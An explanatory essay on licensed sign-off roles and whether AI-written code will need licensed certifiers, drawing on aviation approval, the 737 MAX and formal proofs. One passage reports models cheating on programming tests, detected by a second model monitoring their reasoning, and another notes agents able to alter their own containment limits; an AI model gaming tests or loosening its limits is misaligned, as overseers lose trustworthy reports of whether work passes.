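# Licensed human sign-off in automated industries, and whether software will follow

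## What a licensed sign-off role is

A licensed sign-off role is a job whose holder must personally approve work before it affects the public, or command it while it does, and must answer for the outcome. Airline captains and the engineers who seal building plans hold such roles. Computers took over much of the flying and most of the calculating long ago, but the law still requires a person in each role.

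On a short Airbus A319 flight, one of the two pilots usually flies the take-off by hand and engages the autopilot a few minutes later. The crew then monitor the navigation, other traffic and the state of the aircraft, and in decent visibility a pilot takes the controls again to land. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, analysed a year of flight-recorder data from one A319 fleet, covering about 14,000 flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On 95% of them, the pilots flew by hand for less than seven minutes and 20 seconds. American figures are similar. An audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), describes pilots who spend most of their time monitoring systems and cites an estimate by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that automation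 is in use for 90% of flight time.

None of this weakens the captain's legal position. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a rule in the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes the captain, or pilot in command, "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may break any operating rule in that part of the code as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the breach in writing if the FAA asks.

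In the second scene, a structural engineer in an office is designing a building of a dozen storeys. The engineer enters its geometry, materials and loads (floors, people, wind, snow) into an analysis program. The program calculates the force in every beam and column, compares each with what the building code allows, and prints hundreds of pages of results that no one could produce by hand in the time. The accuracy of those results depends on how well the model matches the real building. If the engineer models the columns as rigidly fixed at the base, but the real foundations let them rotate a little, the results will be wrong for the real building even though the arithmetic is correct. The engineer checks what seems to need checking, then signs and seals the drawings and calculations.

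### The terms

A licence is legal permission that a person must have to do certain work. Voluntary certificates, such as those software vendors sell, attest to skill but are not legally required. (US aviation rules call a pilot's licence a "certificate".) A type rating is added to a pilot's licence and lets the holder fly one type of aircraft, which the eCFR defines as a specific make and basic model, including modifications that don't change its handling. The eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires the rating for anyone commanding a turbojet aeroplane or a large aircraft, meaning one above 12,500 pounds at take-off. A captain with twenty years on one type of jet therefore needs another rating to command a different type.

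The pilot in command, whom airlines call the captain, has final authority and responsibility for a flight. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that someone must designate this person before or during the flight. The role is more a legal status than a position in the cockpit, and it doesn't require being on board. The eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* applies nearly the same words to whoever operates a small commercial drone from the ground.

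A professional engineer (PE) holds a US state licence to offer engineering services to the public and to seal documents. The engineer takes personal responsibility for a plan or report by marking it with this seal, also called a stamp. Even when a firm's unlicensed engineers are capable, their work goes out under a licensed engineer's seal.

### Three jobs that one signature can do

People who defend or attack these roles are often arguing about different things, because a sign-off can serve three purposes. It can catch errors, as when the captain notices that the autopilot is in the wrong mode or the engineer notices the problem with the column base. It can give someone the authority to stop the work or change it. And it can settle who answers for harm, so that if the building fails, a licensing board can revoke a particular person's licence and an injured tenant can sue that person. The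 captain and the engineer are supposed to serve all three purposes, but a sign-off role can serve one without the others.

Some software tools already catch errors without having authority over whether a change goes ahead. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, sells one that reads proposed changes to a program and comments on the lines where it finds bugs. According to the tool's manual, *Code Review*, these findings neither approve a change nor block it. The comments can still be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated Claude reviewer, run retrospectively over the company's own code, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This is the vendor's own test, and the company gives no count of false alarms. Still, a reviewer that can't stop a change and faces no consequences for missing a bug is doing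 real checking if it catches a third of the serious ones.

Authority can exist without an error to catch. A captain who diverts because a passenger has had a heart attack is not correcting a mistake, and every system on the aircraft may be working perfectly. Authority can also exist without anyone being answerable for it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes automatic tests that run on every proposed change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A failed test blocks the change even if the programmer disagrees, but no court can hold a test liable for what it lets through.

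Answering for harm can also be separated from the other parts of the role, as an old abuse shows. Some engineers have taken a fee to seal drawings that they neither directed nor controlled. Licensing boards call this plan stamping and punish it. The stamper has caught no errors and changed nothing, but is still answerable under the seal if the structure fails.

Evidence that people are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes is a strong objection to requiring a human signature on AI-written code if the signature is meant to catch errors, but a much weaker one if it is meant to assign liability. A proposal that makes a person liable without giving them the power to refuse the work is open to a different objection, that it's unfair.

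### Command and approval

Captains and sealing engineers also have different kinds of responsibility, which the popular comparison with autopilots tends to obscure. A captain commands a system while it runs, with new information and chances to act every second, so a bad decision may be recoverable moments later. The job ends when the aircraft is parked. An engineer approves a design before anyone uses it, and may have weeks to think but no control over what happens afterwards. The approval has to hold for a storm that arrives thirty years later, when the engineer may have retired.

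Approving software is closer to the engineer's work than the pilot's. A reviewer reads a change before it goes into use, and the program then runs thousands or millions of times without the reviewer present. Writers on AI nevertheless compare the role to a pilot's. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop*, for instance, advises companies to appoint a "Captain" for the last stretch between an AI system's output and its use, and to rotate the post every thirty days. The advice may be sensible, but much of what this captain oversees is design approval, since it involves checking finished reports, code and emails before they are sent out. Unlike an airline captain's job, the post also requires no licence.

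The comparison with the engineer has limits, because teams can often return software to its previous version within minutes, which is impossible with a building. Wang explains that the Claude Code team releases new features first to Anthropic's own staff and then gradually to the public, while the change's author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch a feature off. The on-call engineer's job is much more like a captain's. Reversing a change doesn't undo a data leak or recall a payment that has already gone out.

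The other difference is volume. A building gets one set of sealed plans and some revisions. According to Wang, changes to Anthropic's main body of code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. No profession that seals designs has worked at close to that rate, and a rule borrowed from construction would have to specify whether sign-off covers each change, each release, or the whole system.

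### AI-written code and the people who approve it

Most commercial software already goes through a form of approval. A programmer, or now an AI agent, changes a separate copy of the program and submits the change as a pull request, which displays the old and new lines side by side. After automatic tests run, a colleague reads the change, asks for corrections and approves it, a step called code review. Someone then merges the change into the main version, from which the company builds what its customers use. The approver of ordinary commercial software needs the employer's permission but no licence, and applies a different kind of standard from an engineer's. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects writing on the subject on a weblog, quotes Google's guidance that reviewers should favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health", even if it isn't perfect. Reviewers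 who follow this guidance judge whether the program has improved, whereas an engineer who seals a building plan vouches for the building's safety. A dangerous design may still be dangerous after it has been improved.

At the leading firms, AI now writes most of the code that goes through this process. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) announced in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers then approve it. Anthropic reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged there as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its leaders put the figure at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. Fortune (2026) reported in January that some engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer write any code themselves. The average across the wider industry is much lower, at about 30%, according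 to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, a survey of developers at more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since Anthropic uses software to attribute merged lines and DX asks developers what share they believe AI wrote, but the gap between 30% and 80% is too wide for the difference in method to explain.

Code review hasn't kept pace with AI-assisted programming. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million recorded events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made programmers more productive, but a good part of the gain never reached the firms' output because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes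 were sent back for revision. Firms can respond by finding more reviewers or by requiring less review. The Claude Code team requires less for some of its code changes. A classifier sorts changes by risk, and those in the lowest tier merge without human approval.

### Three views, and what divides them

Some people expect that software able to do serious harm will come to need a certifying verifier, a named person who approves the code, including AI-written code, and answers for that approval. No such occupation is established yet. Others expect the company to approve the code and answer for it, relying on evidence instead of an individual's signature. That evidence would include tests, operating records and machine-checked proofs, which are mathematical proofs, verified by a computer, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. The most pessimistic expect people to keep approving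 growing amounts of AI-written code with less and less understanding, until approval is a formality that only determines who takes the blame.

The case for licensed sign-off in software depends largely on why the older roles survived. If captains are still in the cockpit because they catch what automation misses, the case depends on whether a person reading code can do the same. If they are there because passengers, unions and legislators want somebody in charge, it depends on politics, and software has no passengers to press for it. It's also unclear what a signature would require. An engineer must have had real control over the work before sealing it, and nobody has settled what would count as control over a program that AI agents wrote overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of that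 codebase in mind. If so, anyone who signed for the whole codebase would only partly understand it.

Captains and professional engineers are scarce partly because the work is hard to learn and partly because the rules on exams, experience and liability limit their numbers. The relative importance of these causes affects whether verifiers who certify software would be a small, well-paid profession or a large clerical one. Verifiers might also perform poorly, because people who supervise reliable machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when their own check should have shown it to be wrong. If that tendency is strong enough in code review, licensing the reviewers won't prevent it.

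Liability may be the hardest question to settle. Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, imagine a financial firm whose AI rewrites its risk software every week, until one version loses $50 million. The team can regenerate the system as it stood that day, but dozens of later versions have overwritten the instructions, constraints and human overrides that shaped it, so no one can explain its behavior. They call this gradual loss of the link between human decisions and what a system does "accountability collapse". They suggest, among other measures, dedicated "regeneration auditors" who would trace decisions from one version to the next, but leave open whether the auditor would be personally liable for the loss or the firm would be.

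## The view that software will need licensed certifiers

The case for a certifying verifier is that once machines write most of the code, too few people will be able to tell whether it works safely and be willing to answer for it if it doesn't. Chen and Stratton's data on overloaded reviewers show that firms are already short of people to do the checking. Getting someone to answer for the result is harder. Customers usually can't judge a program's safety before it fails, and the people it harms may not be customers at all. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, compares this to a city commissioning a bridge whose collapse would harm its citizens. An AI model also has no livelihood for a court to take away. Medicine and construction likewise involved expert work that buyers couldn't judge and that could harm strangers, so lawmakers required a licensed person to take responsibility for it.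 People who hold this view expect them to do the same for dangerous software.

### Two costs that move at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the shortage into an economic model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.) They line up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each a position i between 0 and 1. Having a machine do a task costs

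cost to automate = i / K

where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. A firm automates a task once this cost falls below w, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The share of tasks worth automating is therefore w × K, up to a maximum of 1, and it rises as K grows.

Checking the result has a separate cost:

cost to verify = w × t / S

Here t is the time before a mistake shows itself, and S is the experience of the people who check. An hour's check costs more when an error would take years to surface, because the verifier is paid both for the hour and for remaining answerable until the outcome is known. Similarly, an engineer who seals a design vouches that it will withstand a storm thirty years later. In software, a compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, but a security hole in a third-party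 component can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

Firms will pay for a check only if it costs less than B, their budget for verifying that task. What Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap is the difference between two shares:

gap = share of tasks cheap enough to automate − share cheap enough to verify

Investment in chips and data can raise K quickly, while S grows only as fast as people gain experience, so they expect the gap to widen. Suppose people can afford to check half of all tasks, and that the tasks they can check are spread evenly from easy to hard. When machines can do 40% of tasks, 20% of all tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. When machines can do 80%, that share rises to 40%.

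Firms have a reason to automate these tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. The model measures the damage as

leak = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share of it that people verify, and τ (tau) is how closely the agents' work matches what people wanted. The leak consists of work that passes its tests and looks productive but fails later.

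Catalini and colleagues did not calibrate their model to data. They take the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, and the curves in their charts are illustrations. The model shows how a gap could widen, but it can't be used to measure how wide the gap is now or predict when it will become dangerous.

### Ten times the code, the same review hours

In an invented example, a software team submits 100 changes a week and has 50 hours to review them, or 30 minutes per change. AI agents then raise its output to 1,000 changes while the review hours stay the same, which leaves an average of three minutes per change. If the reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each change they read, 90% go unread. They could instead spend 30 minutes on each of the 50 riskiest changes and about a minute and a half on each of the other 950. Reading everything at the old pace would take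 500 hours a week. If each reviewer can manage 25 hours, the team needs 20 reviewers instead of two.

Suppose also that 95% of the agents' changes do what the team wanted, and treat that share as τ. If the reviewers leave 900 changes unread, the leak is 0.05 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 45 faulty changes a week. Before the agents arrived, the leak was zero, because the team read everything and the equation treats every verified change as safe. That assumption overstates how reliable human reviewers are, and certifiers would be worth much less if they often missed faults.

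### Where the money would go

Catalini and colleagues expect income to move towards the people who verify, for two reasons. One is scarcity. In their model, the economy's effective labour combines human judgement with measurable output, meaning work whose quality can be reduced to numbers:

effective labour = (human judgement)^(1−α) × (measurable output)^α

Machine work counts towards measurable output only if people can verify it. If α is one half, a tenfold rise in measurable output makes an extra unit of judgement worth about 3.2 times as much in effective labour. This result depends heavily on the paper's formula, which was chosen to keep the mathematics manageable. If machines could substitute more easily for human judgement, the value of that judgement would rise less.

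The other reason is liability. A firm in the model weighs the cost of verification against the cost of the leak in lawsuits, insurance and lost reputation. If the leak costs the firm nothing, it spends as little as it can on verification. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert verifiers in fields such as health care, finance and defence, and often to do without them where the harm is spread thinly and nobody has to pay for it. On this account, demand for certifiers depends on legislators, courts and insurers at least as much as on the quality of the code.

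It's less clear that the money would go to a profession. Catalini and colleagues describe a human role close to the certifying verifier, a "named party responsible for outcomes" who brings a licence or a legal duty of care that machines lack. But they expect the best experts to cluster in a few large firms with enough capital to pay when something fails. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini calls this business "liability as a service" and expects the profits to go to companies that can underwrite the risk. A licensed individual who signed off on the work behind the $50 million failure that Kohl and Carro imagined could lose their licence and their house and still leave most of the loss unpaid.

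### Why the arrangement may not last

People in AI use the term "human in the loop" when machines do the work and a person checks it. Catalini and colleagues consider this arrangement unstable because automation reduces the supply of people who can check the work, while the machines learn from those who remain.

The supply falls because experience wears away unless people practise. In the simplified version of the model, S settles at

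S = (routine work + simulated practice) / d

where d is the rate at which experience fades. If automation removed 80% of the practice and nothing replaced it, S would eventually fall by 80% and verification would cost five times as much at the same wage. The fall would be slow. If experience faded at 5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, half of the decline would take about 14 years, long enough for firms to cut junior hiring well before they noticed a shortage of seniors. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop, and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

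The equation leaves out what people learn by checking, which may make the outlook too bleak. A junior who reviews code beside an experienced colleague presumably learns something. Wu (2026) proposes "supervised verification apprenticeships" as one remedy in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a California state senator's town hall in July. She also proposes putting a price on liability for unchecked output, but the slides don't include a licence requirement.

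Experts also help to automate their own work. When a senior engineer rejects a change and explains why, the firm gains a record it can use to train the next system. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse and list code reviews among the records that contribute to it. An expert gains little by refusing to cooperate, since a competitor with similar knowledge will take the fee. A licensed profession could in principle withhold its members' knowledge collectively, but Sharma wants licensing to make engineers share more of what they know, which would probably speed up automation.

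Once a machine can perform a check reliably, by running a test or checking a proof, that check counts in the model as ordinary execution, and its price falls towards the cost of computing. Catalini and colleagues list specialist validators among the first workers to be displaced. They expect the remaining work to go to an ever smaller group of top experts who keep moving on to problems that nobody has yet learned to measure. The model therefore doesn't simply predict a lasting profession of certifiers, and a licence that took years to earn and tested a fixed body of knowledge would suit these experts badly.

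The need for human certifiers depends largely on whether AI can check AI. Catalini and colleagues think firms will be tempted to try this because it is cheap. They think it will produce false confidence, since a checker built like the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. They assume this problem is large without measuring it, and some of their own examples suggest otherwise. In an experiment they cite by Baker and colleagues, models learned to cheat on programming tests, and researchers could see it only because a second model was monitoring the first one's reasoning. Catalini and colleagues also mention an AI security tool that found serious flaws which experienced auditors had missed for years. Shared blind spots are a danger, but these cases suggest that AI checkers will take over much of the work that human certifiers would otherwise do.

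### What a certifier would sign for

No reviewer can do much in three minutes per change, so a workable scheme may need people to sign for something other than individual changes. Meiklejohn (2026) suggests an alternative in *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering*. A structural engineer designs a bridge so that a welder who works correctly can't bring it down, rather than approving each weld. Meiklejohn compares the welders to product managers who describe a feature and let an AI agent write it, and the structural engineer to a platform engineer, who decides how to isolate the parts of a system from one another, how much load the system must bear and when it should automatically reverse a bad change. If a product manager botches a new type of notification, the worst result should be that one notification isn't sent, with payments unaffected.

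This handles the volume of changes better than line-by-line review, since a person could spend weeks examining one platform that then limits the damage from errors in thousands of changes. It also realistically assumes that agents will make mistakes. But welders can't change a bridge's design while they work on it, whereas an agent with broad access to a codebase may be able to alter the limits meant to contain it, which weakens the comparison. Somebody would therefore have to control changes to the platform much more strictly than changes to features. Meiklejohn's evidence comes mostly from building a single app.

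Meiklejohn adopts the engineering profession's division of labour but not its licensing seal. The platform would enforce security and legal standards automatically, and Meiklejohn doesn't think software engineers need the exams that professional engineers take. Meiklejohn does admire the years of supervised practice behind those exams, because he shares Catalini and colleagues' worry about juniors. He doesn't think somebody who has never written a database migration (a change to how a program stores its data) can design a system that keeps migrations safe.

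The comparison with pilots puts more weight on watching software while it runs. *The Software Pilots Manifesto*, signed by Abhishek Chugh, Julian Harris, Luis Bruno and Niall Murphy, all formerly of Google, argues that nobody is clearly accountable when AI-generated software causes harm. It calls for engineers to become "software pilots" who "oversee, intervene, and take responsibility", employers to hire for judgement and verification, and schools to teach the discipline. This fits the on-call engineer who can switch off a failing feature. But an airline captain also has final authority over the flight, and a regulator can take away the captain's licence. The manifesto offers a course but doesn't call for a licence, and it doesn't specify who would hold a software pilot to account or whether the pilot could stop a release that the employer wanted.

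### Licensing the people who build AI

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes in the law-review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that Congress create a federal board to license anyone who builds commercial AI products. The board would define what counts as AI engineering, set training requirements, and punish serious failures with fines, suspension or loss of the licence. Academic research and open-source work would be exempt. Courts would judge engineers by their profession's own standard of care, as they judge doctors. In the earlier essay, Sharma imagines senior engineers putting an "official stamp of approval" on a finished product.

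The stamp would give engineers some power to refuse a deadline that left no time for safety checks, because an employer who overrode the refusal would also risk liability. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do. The standards could also require engineers to keep a record of their decisions, the kind that Kohl and Carro's imagined firm had lost, so that an injured person could find out where the work went wrong.

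Sharma's licence is for people who build AI systems, not for people who approve the code those systems write. If a bank used a commercial AI model to write its payment software, the model's developers would need licences, but the bank's reviewers might not. Adrian Gropper, a reader commenting on *Licensing AI Engineers* (Schneier, 2024), came closer to the certifying verifier. Gropper suggested that the law license people who apply AI on behalf of clients, as it licenses doctors to use drugs that companies make.

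Sharma's evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence that a licence would prevent it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare, and a review Sharma cites found none of 62 such models fit for clinical use. The review shows that developers did poor work on tools meant for patients, but not that an exam or a disciplinary board would have prevented it.

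Critics doubt that AI engineering has standards for a board to enforce. Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who has explored malpractice liability for software engineers, is sceptical of extending it to AI engineers because their field is young and lacks consensus. Sharma replies that licensing would force the field to mature, and that even crude rules can forbid the worst practices. In Fordham University's interview *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, Sharma adds that a professional standard can accept several schools of thought if each has scientific support. Such a standard works for flagrant failures, such as never testing a medical model on patients unlike those in its training data, but it's less help in deciding whether a reviewer who spent three minutes on a change was negligent.

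Sharma responds to the complaint that licences would chill innovation by saying that research would stay free of licensing, and that keeping some bad products off the market would be no great loss. Schneier, who writes on computer security, sees the appeal of licensing but has never thought it feasible. One of his readers asked how it could be enforced when people can download models from anywhere. Limiting the licence to commercial products would partly address this, since a hospital usually buys from a company within a court's jurisdiction.

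Sharma takes most seriously the objection that professions use licensing to keep competitors out. Sharma concedes that some American licences are hard to defend, and notes that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. The proposed remedies include giving half the board's seats to people who don't practise, and enforcing antitrust law against boards that restrict entry without good reason. Catalini and colleagues' equations suggest that a board that kept verifiers scarce would also raise their wages, and so the cost of verification. Firms would then have more reason to ship unchecked software wherever the law still allowed it. A strict licence that covered little software could therefore leave more code unchecked overall.

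### What would bear the view out

If the view is right, laws or insurance contracts should begin to require a named person's approval for some kinds of software, probably in medicine and finance first. People who sign should earn more than equally skilled reviewers who don't, because they would be paid for bearing the risk. Certified software should sell for more than similar uncertified software. There should also be cases in which a certifier blocks a release and the employer backs down.

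Sharma expects lawsuits to lead to licensing. According to Sharma, American doctors opposed licensing until patients began suing them in large numbers, and then lobbied for it. If AI companies follow the same path, they would start asking for licences after losing a series of expensive lawsuits.

If liability rose and firms responded only by buying insurance and better automatic checks, that would count against the view. An early case looks closer to this outcome. Catalini and colleagues report that in February 2026 ElevenLabs launched an AI voice agent with insurance against its failures. To get the cover, the company worked with a specialist underwriter and put the agent through simulated attacks to earn a certificate called AIUC-1. The certificate applies to the product rather than to a person, and the insurers carry the risk.

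## The view that evidence and company approval will replace personal sign-off

Since the 1980s, aircraft software has won approval much as ElevenLabs' voice agent did, on evidence about the product. Airline captains need a licence, but the programmers who write flight-control software don't, and no engineer has to seal the code. The manufacturer collects evidence that the software does what it should, and the regulator, or someone acting for it, decides whether that evidence is good enough. People who expect AI-written code to be approved the same way think evidence protects the public better than a signature. They also point out that AI is making mathematical proof, one of the strongest kinds of evidence, much cheaper to produce.

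### How aircraft software wins approval

Airliner manufacturers follow a software standard called DO-178C. RTCA, an American body in which companies and regulators write aviation standards together, published it in 2011, and the FAA accepts it as one way to show that software meets the safety rules. Engineers first assess the safety of a whole system, such as the brakes or the autopilot, and work out the worst that could happen if its software failed. The severity of that outcome determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the manufacturer must meet.

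| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew close to overwhelmed | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slightly smaller safety margin | 26 | 2 |
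| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Each objective is a claim that the manufacturer must support, for example that the code meets its written requirements. Independence means that someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, does the checking. Engineers must also be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that address it, and the code back to a requirement.

The tests become more demanding as the level rises. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, the panels that help an aircraft stay on the runway, only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. At level B, the tests must make the whole decision come out both true and false. One test with both conditions true and another with the wheels in the air would be enough, but a faulty program that ignored the throttle would pass both. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the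 result by itself. This requires a third test, with the wheels on the ground and the throttle open, which the faulty program would fail.

None of this depends on who wrote the code, so in principle the method suits code written by AI as well as code written by humans. It has also worked well. Investigators have rarely, if ever, traced a fatal airliner crash to code that didn't meet its requirements. When software has contributed to accidents, the requirements were usually wrong.

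### Who approves it

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine all this evidence, so US law lets it delegate. It can authorise an individual engineer, called a designated engineering representative, to approve technical data in a particular field such as software. The representative signs a form stating that the data complies with the rules. The FAA can also authorise a company, under what is called an organization designation authorization. Selected employees then make findings on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries.

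In the aviation precedent, programmers need no licence, but named people still decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and the FAA can take away their authority to do so. A designated engineering representative resembles a certifying verifier in that respect. The main difference is that passengers' families would normally sue the manufacturer or the airline, not the representative.

### The 737 MAX

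Delegated approval failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

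The MCAS code met its requirements, but the requirements and the safety assessment behind them were wrong. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. That rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that key FAA certification engineers didn't know.

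These mistakes were harder to catch because the FAA had delegated much of the work on MCAS to Boeing. According to the House committee, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 said they perceived undue pressure. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to a settlement of more than $2.5 billion over a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the Boeing pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him.

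Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event. Congress changed the approval system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with those employees. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical design features. Before the Act, the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. It returned part of that task to Boeing in September 2025.

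Congress kept delegation and the evidence-based system, and did not require licences for the engineers who write flight software. It did give more protection to the individuals who judge the evidence, which suggests that company approval is weak when the approvers can't safely refuse their employer. The crashes also showed a problem that better tests would not have fixed, since software can pass every test against a bad requirement.

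### What a machine-checked proof is

Testing a program means trying some inputs and hoping that it also works on the rest. Even a program that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 pairs of inputs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. A proof that the program is correct covers every pair at once, just as a proof about triangles covers every triangle.

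Proving a program correct requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a mathematical description of what each instruction in the program does. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that any program that follows those instructions must meet the specification. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails.

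Because the kernel checks the proof, its writer doesn't have to be reliable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI models, because the kernel rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer AI code with such a proof to handwritten code.

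A standard teaching example shows what the kernel can't check. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification:

for every list xs: sort(xs) is in ascending order

The program could ignore its input and always return an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so it counts as sorted. The proof would be short and valid, and the program would be useless. The usual correction adds a second condition:

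for every list xs: sort(xs) is in ascending order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs

A permutation contains the same items, each the same number of times. Given [3, 1, 3], the program must now return [1, 3, 3]. It can't return the empty list or [1, 3], which is missing one of the threes. For plain numbers, only one output meets both conditions.

A program proven to meet its specification may still fall short of what the company wants. Suppose the specification only requires customers to be sorted by surname. It allows two customers called Smith to appear in either order, which could matter if the older account should come first. It also sets no time limit, so a program that took a week to sort a thousand names would satisfy it. Only someone who knows what the list is for can decide whether these omissions matter. Even a valid proof that MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737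 MAX, met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

### How often specifications are wrong

People make such mistakes even in small programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems with specifications that human experts wrote in Lean. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of them. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

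More than half of the 80 errors came from the way people had translated an idea into Lean. In the most common type, the writer used "and" where "if … then" belonged. Take a program that should return the largest number in a list:

intended: if the list is not empty, then the result is its largest number

written: the list is not empty, and the result is its largest number

The written version is false for an empty list whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. An agent that tries to prove a program correct against it will fail and may work out why. A specification that requires too little is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed. When Sosso and colleagues had agents write programs and prove them against the original specifications, this exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. In most of the other cases, the agents produced a program and a valid proof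 that it met the wrong specification.

These results also partly favour AI, because experts made the mistakes and AI agents found them, mostly by writing a second specification from the same English description and comparing the two. The best agent wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems, though that count relies on the agent's own verdicts, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. In 13 cases, the agents' specification and the original were both reasonable but meant different things, often because the description didn't cover unusual inputs. Comparing specifications can reveal such a disagreement, but somebody still has to say which meaning the customer wanted.

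### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Until recently, proving software correct was too expensive for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a compiler from 2005, among the first big successes. The best-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel that keeps programs on the same machine from interfering with one another. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Experts are still extending the seL4 proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains them, announced in August that it had proved that seL4 prevents unauthorised information leaks on one family of processors, more than two years after proving that the kernel functioned correctly there.

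In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a far larger project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof.

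Anthropic and Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, so they didn't have to write a new specification for each library. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to look for crashes. Google runs these tests on important open-source software through its OSS-Fuzz project. The team turned the expected result of each test into a statement about every input, Claude wrote a proof, and Rocq's kernel checked it. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the code correctly.

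According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, each test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, with all their code in a single file, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't cover other parts of the libraries or rule out other kinds of bug.

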